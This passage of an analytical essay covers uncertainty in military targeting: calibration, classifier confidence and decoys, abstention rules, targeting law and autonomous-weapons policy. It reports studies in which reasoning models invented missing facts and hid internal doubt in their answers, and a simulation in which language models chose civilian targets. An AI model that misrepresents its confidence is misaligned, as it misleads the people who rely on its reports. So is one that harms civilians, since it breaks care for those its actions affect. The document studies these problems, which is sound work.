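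The officer can still go wrong in several ways. If a second man calls out "descending" and the officer trusts the report fully and counts it as new evidence, his estimate will rise from 0.75 to 0.92. It should stay at 0.75 if the second man was only repeating the first. Multiplying is also valid only if silence and descent are unrelated once the type of aircraft is known, but an airliner with an electrical failure might be both silent and descending. The result also depends on the prior. If only one aircraft in fifty were hostile, the same silence and trusted report would bring the officer to just 0.2.

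Deception does more damage than noise. Noise is equally likely whichever hypothesis is true, so it weakens a report without reversing what it indicates. A planted signal is most likely when the enemy wants it believed, so it can point to the wrong conclusion. An attacker who knows that ships treat silence as suspicious will answer the radio as an airline pilot would, and then the officer's 0.9 is badly wrong. Bayes' rule still holds, but the officer has to account for deception when he sets the probabilities.

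*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgement is true from the analyst's confidence in that estimate. The officer at 0.58 will move to 0.75 if he learns that the report was genuine, or back to 0.43 if he learns that it was noise. Another officer might also be at 0.58 after a dozen sound checks, with nothing left to find out. Although their probabilities are equal, only the first officer has a good reason to ask for another altitude reading.

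### Scoring a judgement

If an officer estimates a 0.75 probability that an aircraft is hostile, one outcome cannot show whether the estimate was good, because the aircraft might be an airliner even if he reasoned perfectly. Many estimates are needed to judge his calibration, which is how closely his stated confidence matches how often he is right. If he is well calibrated, about three-quarters of all the aircraft he puts at 0.75 should prove hostile.

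The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. In the example below, three imaginary officers each assess the same ten aircraft, two of which are hostile.

| Officer | Estimates that the aircraft is hostile | Calibration | Brier score |
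|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 for all ten | Perfect | 0.16 |
| B | 0.9 for the two hostile aircraft, 0.1 for the eight civil ones | Underconfident | 0.01 |
| C | 1.0 for five aircraft, including both hostile ones, and 0 for the other five | Overconfident | 0.30 |

Officer A is perfectly calibrated but can't help a captain who needs to know which two aircraft are hostile. B can tell them apart every time but loses a little by being underconfident. C has some useful information, since both hostile aircraft are among the five he rated 1.0, but he scores worse than someone who says 0.5 for every aircraft. If he had said 0.4 for those five instead, he would have scored 0.12 and beaten A.

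Statisticians show this by splitting the score into three terms. It equals the variance of the outcomes, minus a term for discrimination (how well the estimates separate events that happen from those that do not), plus a term for miscalibration. For C, this gives 0.16 − 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.30.

### Overconfident officials and underconfident analysts

Most of the officials whom Friedman (2025) surveyed for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* resembled Officer C. At four defence colleges, he collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

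Statements that the officials put at 90 per cent were true 57 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so the typical official would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit of their knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

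The officials Friedman surveyed also leaned towards saying yes. He asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110 per cent on average. A staff officer who asks "is it a fighter?" may therefore get a higher figure for "fighter" than one who asks how likely each kind of aircraft is. Friedman recommends the second way of asking.

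A random subset of officials first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident their predecessors had been. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they became more cautious. That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would still have scored better by always saying 50 per cent.

People put less work into a survey than into a real decision, and Friedman treats his results only as a measure of intuition. Measured overconfidence also depends on the questions, since a quiz made up of surprising facts would make anyone look overconfident. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found the same pattern in virtually every subset, so a few bad questions cannot explain the pattern. The whole set could still be harder than the questions these people answer at work.

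Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa, written by 15 Canadian government analysts between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' internal drafts included numerical probabilities, such as 9/10 for "almost certain", which did not appear in the finished reports. Outside experts checked the outcomes. The forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and the Brier score was 0.074. Like Officer B, the analysts erred mainly by being underconfident.

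Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numbered forecasts, which were worded too loosely to score, and others that had no number. When they put such cases back with middling values, the score worsened only to between 0.09 and 0.10. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study by the same researchers, again found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts.

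Several differences could explain why one group claimed too much and the other too little:

- Difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. As the Canadian researchers wrote in Policy Options, a policy magazine, it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time.
- Accountability. The analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager and to sceptical readers in government. Nobody was going to call Friedman's officials to account for a survey answer.
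- Procedure. A Canadian forecast went through a manager and often through colleagues before it counted. A survey answer is one person's first thought.
- Choice of question. Analysts largely decide which forecasts to put in a report, while the officials had to answer whatever they were given.

Researchers disagree about the role of forecast difficulty. Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence on the forecasts that their coders rated harder, the opposite of the usual pattern, and they think it reflects a professional habit of caution when much is at stake. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) question how hard those forecasts were. Over half of all the forecasts earned a nearly perfect score, 96 per cent looked less than a year ahead, and the coders rated difficulty after the event, when outcomes look more predictable. The later Canadian study found no sign that easy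 topics were the main reason for the good results. The disagreement remains unresolved because nobody has given both groups the same questions.

A correction that helps overconfident forecasters would harm underconfident ones. Friedman advises officials to treat a "likely" as closer to 60 per cent than to 90. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts by making them more extreme, so that 0.75 became 0.9 and 0.9 became 1. A headquarters needs a record of its own accuracy to know which way to adjust. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not keep one. A commander in a sudden crisis probably resembles Friedman's officials more than the Canadians, since he too answers questions he did not choose, on first impressions and without a reviewer.

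Even a good forecasting record would not show how serious the errors were. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the Brier score treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad. An analyst whose only wrong forecast was about the outbreak of a world war would still have an excellent score.

### Words or numbers

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the phrase meant a chance of about 30 per cent, but Kennedy took the wording as encouragement. A number would have prevented that misunderstanding, but many intelligence officers resist using numbers because they think a figure makes a guess look scientific and so encourages rash action.

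Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether stating probabilities as numbers makes people rash. They asked 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online to judge proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building, while others read that the chance was 65 per cent. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with numbers. In the main group of 208 officials, support across all the operations hardly changed. The study found no sign that numbers made participants rash, but it can't show whether the more cautious answers were better, because the operations were invented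 and had no outcomes.

Percentages did reduce the accuracy of the people making the estimates. In a second experiment, participants judged 35 statements, using either percentages or seven set phrases from "remote" to "almost certainly". Those who used percentages gave extreme estimates more often, and the officials among them scored between 6 and 14 per cent worse, depending on how the researchers converted the phrases into numbers. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the loss, and there was no reliable difference in the better half. Using words did not prevent overconfidence either. In Friedman's 2025 survey, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time.

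### How machines express uncertainty

A machine's confidence score may not match how often it is right. When a classifier gives vehicles a score of 0.6 for "tank", nothing guarantees that six in ten of them are tanks. A neural network, the usual kind of classifier, computes a raw number for each label, and a formula turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. Training rewards the network for raising the correct label's score even when that label already has the highest score. Guo and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident.

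Their preferred correction is temperature scaling, in which developers divide all the raw numbers by a constant T before applying the formula. They choose T so that the scores match the success rate on labelled images that the network did not train on. If the raw numbers for "tank" and "lorry" are 3 apart, the score for "tank" is 0.95 when T is 1 and 0.82 when T is 2, but the order of the labels never changes.

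Temperature scaling works as long as new images resemble those used to choose the temperature. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that calibration deteriorated as images were distorted more heavily, and that a temperature chosen on clean images did not repair it. Smoke and snow will also distort images. An enemy can make the scores misleading by using decoys. If he parks a rubber decoy beside every real tank, and the classifier cannot tell them apart, about half of its confident "tank" labels will be wrong, however carefully its makers calibrated it.

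Another approach is to train several networks and see whether they agree. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed training copies of one network from different random starting points and averaging their scores. If five copies give a vehicle 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 for "tank", the average is 0.62, but the spread shows that the copies have learned different rules and that the training images are not enough to determine which is right. If all five had given 0.62, the problem would more likely be the picture itself, and a closer look with a better camera might help. The method assumes that the copies make different mistakes, but copies trained on the same images share many, so all of them can mistake a good decoy for a tank. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a slight alteration that causes one network to misclassify an image often has the same effect on another network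 trained separately.

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, replaces the single label with a list. Developers take perhaps a thousand labelled images that the network has not seen and note the score it gives to the correct label in each. They then find the level that 90 per cent of those scores reach. If that level is 0.15, the program lists every label that scores at least 0.15 for a new image, so a vehicle with 0.6 for "tank", 0.3 for "lorry" and 0.1 for "bus" comes out as "tank or lorry". Apart from a small correction for the size of the sample, the list will contain the true label at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, but its lists will be long. A long list is a natural signal to abstain and pass the case to a person.

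The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same source as the thousand, and only on average. If tanks are rare, the lists might include the correct label for 97 per cent of lorries but only 60 per cent of tanks. An enemy chooses what the camera sees and has every reason to look for the 10 per cent of cases where the list omits the correct label.

None of these methods helps much when no label fits the object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) generated images that look to people like static or abstract patterns, and a network labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. Developers therefore add a detector that measures how much a new image differs from the training images. If the difference is too great, the detector flags the image as one whose correct label may not be on the classifier's list.

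The detector relies on dangerous inputs looking unfamiliar, but decoy makers try to make theirs look ordinary. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the published methods they tested for detecting doctored images, usually by designing the images with the detector in mind. An enemy could also display hundreds of odd but harmless objects, so that the program passes everything to its operators and overloads them.

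A different type of sensor probably helps more against decoys than a sixth network, because a rubber tank has to be warm as well as tank-shaped to look real on a thermal camera. The same principle applied in the aircraft example, where new evidence counted in full only if it was independent of what the officer already had.

### Language models that answer anyway

When asked how sure it is, a language model will reply with a phrase or a percentage. This reply is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it is informative only if training has tied it to how often the model is right. The evidence on this is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that, with the right prompt, larger models gave better calibrated probabilities. Other researchers have found that stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy and carries over badly to new kinds of question. OpenAI's technical report on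 GPT-4 (2023) shows that the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions before the final stages of training and less well calibrated afterwards.

Outsiders can also easily manipulate confidence expressed in words. If an enemy plants one false report and a headquarters receives five paraphrases of it, a model's summary of the file may describe the claim as well supported.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models avoid giving a definite answer when they should. The researchers gave 20 models 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions rest on a false premise, and some concern things nobody knows. Others lack a necessary fact, which most closely matches a commander's problem. To make these incomplete questions, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted the background,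 leaving only the final question. A model passed if it said that it did not know, pointed out what was missing or otherwise avoided a definite answer.

Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of famous unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. The most surprising result was that two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models from which they were made. They often invented the missing fact. In many cases their working expressed doubt but their final answer did not. This did not meet the definition of doubt applied to commanders, because the uncertainty changed nothing that followed.

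An instruction describing when to hold back helped considerably, without making the models refuse many questions they could have answered. Another language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers 88 per cent of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores should not stand in for those of current models.

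*AbstentionBench* also suggests a cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tracked one family of models through successive training stages and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewards answers a program can check. They suspect that this reward trains a model to give a definite answer whatever the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this view with evidence that reasoning models detect internally that a problem cannot be solved but do not indicate this in their answers. If that is right, much of the problem comes from what training rewards, which developers can change.

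Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to the tests developers use to compare their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

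Their remedy is to penalise errors and announce the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 50 per cent sure would lose a point on average by answering and should abstain.

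The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (April 2026), calls tests that state their penalty "open-rubric" evaluations. It also explains more precisely where the errors begin. Even if every sentence in the training text were true, a model would still make mistakes about facts that appear there only once, such as a stranger's birthday, because no pattern connects them to anything else. A model can learn grammar reliably because grammar recurs. Many of the facts a headquarters asks about are one-offs, such as where a particular battalion spent last night.

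Three of the four researchers gave OpenAI as their affiliation in 2025, and the company has an interest in blaming shared tests rather than its own training choices. Their arithmetic is still correct, but the penalty only gives a model a reason to abstain when p is low. It does not make p accurate, and a convincing false report raises p in a model just as it does in an officer. The value of t must also come from outside the model. An examiner can pick any number for a quiz, but for a commander t corresponds to the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than holding back. That threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

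## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to use force

The officer on watch now puts the probability that the aircraft is hostile at 0.75 if he trusts the report that it is descending, or 0.58 if he thinks the report may well be noise. Neither figure alone determines whether the ship should fire.

### The action threshold

The captain can make two mistakes. He can attack a civil aircraft, with a loss of A, or he can hold fire against a hostile one, with a loss of H. Suppose that correct choices cost nothing and that p is the probability that the aircraft is hostile. The expected losses are then:

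- if he fires, (1 − p) × A
- if he holds fire, p × H

Firing has the lower expected loss when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

p > A / (A + H)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If the captain counts a wrongful attack as twice as bad as wrongly holding fire, the losses are 2 and 1 and the threshold is 0.67. If the probability that the aircraft is hostile is 0.75, firing has an expected loss of 0.5 and holding fire 0.75, so he should attack. If the probability is 0.58, firing has an expected loss of 0.84 and holding fire 0.58, so he should spare the aircraft. Whether the ship fires therefore depends on the officer's doubt about a single altitude report.

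The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses. The invented figures below show how much the threshold can change while the evidence stays the same.

| Situation | Loss from a wrongful attack | Loss from wrongly holding fire | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small drone, probably with nobody aboard, nears a crowded ship | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| The aircraft in the example | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
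| The same aircraft, but the ship's short-range guns would stop three attacks in four | 2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| The same aircraft, but the ship has no crew | 2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The rule assumes that p is accurate. A captain as overconfident as the officials Friedman surveyed could estimate a probability above a threshold of 0.67 when the true probability was well below it. People can also count the same danger twice. If an intelligence officer raises his estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 because a missed attacker could sink the ship, the captain will count that danger again when setting the threshold.

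Governments limit how the captain may weigh possible losses, through treaties and rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may open fire. Without these limits, he could count his own crew a hundred times more heavily than a plane full of strangers and use the result to justify firing at almost anything. The orders usually describe signs of hostile intent instead of giving probabilities, and a government can make them stricter than the law when a mistake might widen a war. It can also reserve the gravest choices for itself. Marc Garlasco, who worked on the Pentagon's target lists for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. The captain keeps some discretion because nobody can foresee every encounter, and because navies expect him to defend his ship.

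### What the law requires in case of doubt

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

- Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to consider that person a civilian.
- Article 52(3) deals with objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether one of them is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.
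- Article 57(2)(b) requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. They must do the same if they can expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Doubt still matters during the attack, because new information can oblige them to stop. These rules mostly protect people and property on land. For operations at sea and in the air, the treaty requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses and leaves much of the detail to other law.

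The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so its position depends on which rules it accepts as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual quoted the two doubt rules but denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, according to *A Commentary on the Amendments*, a post on Articles of War, a blog run by the US military academy at West Point. The December 2016 edition kept that position, according to *Redefining Doubt*, another post on the blog.

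The Pentagon had given its reasons in a 1992 report on the Gulf War. It argued that Article 52(3) makes the attacker responsible for finding out how a building is being used, although the defender knows and the attacker usually does not. It also argued that the rule required a certainty seldom available in combat and encouraged defenders to mix military targets with civilians. The older manual included a similar claim that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians. Defenders do hide among civilians, but they had reasons to do so before anyone wrote the rule down. The argument also gives little guidance about a person whom nobody is using as cover.

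On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position and required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* quotes the new text, which describes the presumption as a starting point for the commander's good-faith judgement. When the department announced the revision, it pointed to a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets, but affirmed that the law does not stop commanders from acting quickly on good-faith assessments. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, judged the changes to the department's legal position significant but thought they created confusion about how to carry them out.

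Much of the confusion is about how much doubt is enough. In Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a lawyer who used to advise on targeting writes that there is almost always some doubt. He objects that an adviser must now tell a commander to presume a target is civilian without being able to say how much certainty overcomes that presumption. Every military practitioner he had spoken to disliked the change, though he does not claim to have done a systematic survey.

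States and courts have looked for a standard between certainty and "more likely than not". If any doubt triggered the presumption of civilian status, hardly any attack would be lawful. But if "more likely than not" were enough, a commander could attack a hundred people, each 51 per cent likely to be a combatant, and expect to kill 49 civilians. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander has assessed the information available, and that the rule does not override his duty to protect his troops. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone in the attacker's circumstances, with the same information, could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant. People can disagree about how to apply either test, but neither permits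 an attack on suspicion alone.

### Why the law does not supply a number

The law governs what an attacker does to check a target as well as what he concludes about it. This is one problem with turning "reasonable" into a probability threshold, say 0.8, even though a legal adviser could then give the commander a rule he could apply in seconds. Suppose an officer is 90 per cent sure that a house contains a command post, and he has a drone overhead that could check in two minutes. If he attacks without checking, he may breach the duty to verify. Another officer who is only 85 per cent sure after every feasible check might have a better legal case.

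What counts as reasonable also varies with the circumstances. A soldier under fire from a window has seconds to decide, while a planner may have weeks to study a building. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues that the required certainty should depend on factors such as the military value at stake and the harm a mistake would do. This resembles the action threshold, but a commander cannot lawfully complete the calculation in the usual way.

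Suppose a man on a village roof is holding something that might be a radio, and the brigade commander thinks there is a 0.3 probability that he is directing artillery. If he is, ten soldiers will die. If he is not, an attack kills one civilian. If each death counts equally, the threshold for attacking is 1/11, or about 0.09, so under the formula the commander should shoot him. Almost any reading of Article 50(1) forbids targeting him at 0.3, because he is probably a civilian. The number of soldiers at risk can justify more effort to find out what he is doing, or moving the column, but it cannot make a probable civilian a lawful target. A commander can therefore set an action threshold that requires more certainty than the law does, but cannot use the threshold to justify acting on less.

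Even if a commander is certain that a lorry is carrying ammunition and is therefore a military objective, attacking it beside a full hospital may still be unlawful because of the expected civilian harm. That judgement requires weighing lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A fixed probability threshold would also encourage people to inflate their estimates. If everyone in a headquarters knows that an attack requires a probability of 0.8, people will raise some estimates from 0.75 to 0.8.

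### Building a machine that can abstain

Software cannot directly apply a standard like "reasonable". A program that sounds an alarm or releases a weapon based on a classifier's score has to compare that score with a numerical threshold, which somebody has to choose. Programmers can at least add a third option besides firing and holding fire, which is to abstain and pass the decision to a person.

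In papers of 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should refer a case to a person instead of deciding it. He was first interested in machines that read printed characters and could set aside a smudged one for a clerk. In the simplest version of his reject rule, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every referral a penalty of c. The machine accepts its most probable label only if that label's probability is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for a referral is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the probability must be at least 90 per cent.

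The same reasoning works with unequal losses. Suppose that the ship's computer may fire by itself, that the losses are still 2 and 1, and that asking the captain costs c. The computer should choose whichever action has the lowest expected loss:

- fire if (1 − p) × 2 is less than c, which means that p is above 1 − c/2
- hold fire if p is below c
- otherwise, ask the captain

If c is 0.3, the computer fires above 0.85, holds fire below 0.3 and refers everything in between to a person, including the example aircraft at either 0.58 or 0.75. If c is 0.6, it refers only cases between 0.6 and 0.7, so it would attack the aircraft at 0.75 and hold fire at 0.58. Once c reaches 0.67, the computer decides every case itself.

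Asking the captain whether to fire causes delay, takes his attention and risks a wrong answer. All three drawbacks grow during a mass attack, so a program that updates c, its combined measure of them, will consult people least when it is firing most. That policy is optimal given the program's inputs, but it would conflict with a government's promise of human judgement over each shot.

Chow's rule also treats the person as equally useful in every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed training a program to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who receives its referrals, an approach now called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed it further in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Developers collect past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer, then train the program to label a case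 or hand it over. If the program correctly identifies 70 per cent of blurred thermal images and an analyst 60 per cent, the program should keep those images, even though it is unsure of them. If it correctly identifies 85 per cent of vehicles in a market and the analyst 95 per cent, it should pass those on, provided that the improvement is worth the analyst's time.

This needs records that armed forces often lack. They may never establish who was in a vehicle they struck, and they rarely establish who was in the vehicles they spared. An analyst's accuracy may also change. A program trained on the decisions of rested analysts in an office will overestimate the accuracy of a tired analyst at night, particularly if it has been sending that analyst only the hardest cases.

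Referring detections to a person for review can create an unmanageable workload. If a system makes 1,000 detections a day and refers a tenth of them, one person spending five minutes on each will need more than eight hours. If a sandstorm or a batch of decoys raises the share to 40 per cent, the headquarters will need four people or have to cut the time for each case to about a minute. A cursory review may be little better than none, but it still produces a record of human approval.

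A weapon may be unable to contact anyone because the enemy has jammed its radio. Its designers must therefore decide in advance what it will do when the evidence is too weak to justify firing. A drone searching for tanks can turn back or crash in an empty field. A gun protecting a ship from missiles can only fire or risk a missile hitting the ship, so holding fire can also get people killed.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

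The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The latest published version took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate these weapons. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

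The rule is a form of abstention triggered by a departure from the commander's limits. It does not mention doubt about what the target is. A commander could perhaps include a minimum confidence in the limits, but a weapon that misidentifies a school bus in the right area and at the right time has not obviously exceeded them. The provision also sets no threshold, though the directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

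"Appropriate levels" is also looser than some officials suggest. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS, June 2026), a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, a human operator had always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. That cannot mean a person approves each shot, because the directive includes a process for approving autonomous weapons.

The text may soon change, or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by about 3 September) and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not mention a new version, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon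 revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the revised doctrine as foreseeing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also adds material on limiting civilian harm, and it came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

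Members of Congress have pressed for more caution. In a June letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from attacking American troops. He warned that an enemy might provoke such incidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste. The House Armed Services Committee wanted the directive to cover mission planning as well, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then apply to software that proposes targets to people, where a doubtful identification can do as much harm as in a weapon. The committee put the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, which was not yet law as of 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

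### Arkin's case for a machine with nothing to lose

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that machines could eventually handle doubtful targets better than soldiers do. He makes the case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A soldier who is unsure about a figure in a doorway may die if he waits, so he has a strong reason to shoot. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire, move closer for a better look and, if necessary, let the other side shoot first.

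Arkin adds that a robot would feel no anger or desire for revenge, and could combine reports from more sensors than a person can follow. He says it could also avoid scenario fulfilment, citing the case that investigators saw in the crew of the Vincennes. He claims only that robots might behave better than people, not that they would be perfect, and he has a low opinion of how people behave. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

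Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a component between the robot's planning software and its weapon. The governor blocks lethal force unless the rules of engagement call for it and no law forbids it, so the robot holds fire by default. Arkin proposed such robots for narrow tasks alongside soldiers, and he has supported a moratorium on their use until they can meet his standard.

The argument is attractive because removing the crew cut the loss from wrongly holding fire from 1 to 0.1, which raised the action threshold from 0.67 to 0.95. At a probability of 0.75, an uncrewed ship could therefore have let the aircraft come closer, and the system replacing the crew might then have identified it.

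But a high threshold restrains a machine only if its confidence score falls when it is more likely to be wrong. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has long objected that machines cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians, especially when the fighters wear no uniform. If a classifier gives a farmer carrying a spade a score of 0.97 for "armed man", the score passes the threshold, and the robot can fire on him even though it has no need to protect itself. Confidence scores are least reliable in smoke, in unfamiliar places and against deliberate deception, where Arkin most needs the robot to hold fire. A program may lack a human bias towards seeing an F-14, but it can still attach a military signal to the wrong aircraft and keep the label despite contrary evidence, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Arkin could fairly answer that engineers can correct such a fault in every copy of a program, which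 nobody can do with soldiers. But the engineers have to find the fault first, and Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in computer simulations, which provide little evidence of how well a robot would recognise people in a real street.

Fear can influence when a robot uses force even if the robot feels none, because people decide how much evidence it needs. After losing a ship, an angry or frightened navy could lower that threshold in all its robots overnight. Soldiers given the same order would carry it out differently, and some would hesitate. The robots would all comply, which is an advantage when the order is wise.

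A language model's threshold for using force may be one that nobody deliberately chose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 picked military actions. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an armed force choosing between them would also be choosing between different tolerances for killing civilians. The models accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on, although they had no lives to lose and nothing to avenge, which shows that a lack of fear is not enough to produce restraint. These are older, general-purpose models, and Drinkall did not measure whether they abstained when unsure, so the results do not show how a purpose-built system would behave.

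Suppliers can set limits too, but governments may not accept them. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions. The White House memorandum later told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. According to the memorandum, the chain of command is responsible for such choices. This gives the public someone to hold responsible, but the chain of command could still choose a bad threshold.

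Arkin's argument also assumes that little is lost when the robot is lost. A commander with only three expensive drones may protect them almost as carefully as a crew. If an enemy learns that the robots never shoot first, it can destroy them one at a time, and the commander will then want them to fire on weaker evidence. Robots also often protect people. Directive 3000.09 exempts some autonomous weapons from its special senior review, including supervised ones that defend staffed bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks. For these weapons, the loss from wrongly holding fire includes the people they defend, so the evidence required to fire falls back towards what a frightened crew would require.

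A simpler way to take the soldier's life out of the decision is to let him operate the robot from a safe place, but distance does not guarantee restraint either. In February 2010 a Predator drone crew in Nevada watched a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and repeatedly interpreted what they saw as signs of a Taliban force. American helicopters then attacked, killing at least 15 civilians. The drone crew were in no danger, but they were trying to protect American soldiers a few miles from the convoy. An autonomous robot with the same task would have the same reason to fire early, unless its designers gave those soldiers' lives less weight than the crew did.

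Arkin's case is strongest for an uncrewed machine that protects nobody in immediate danger and is free to retreat, such as a robot sent ahead to look inside a building. It could hold fire over almost any doubt, even a small one. It would usually also have time to ask a person, unless the enemy had jammed its communications link.

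## Acting now or waiting for more information

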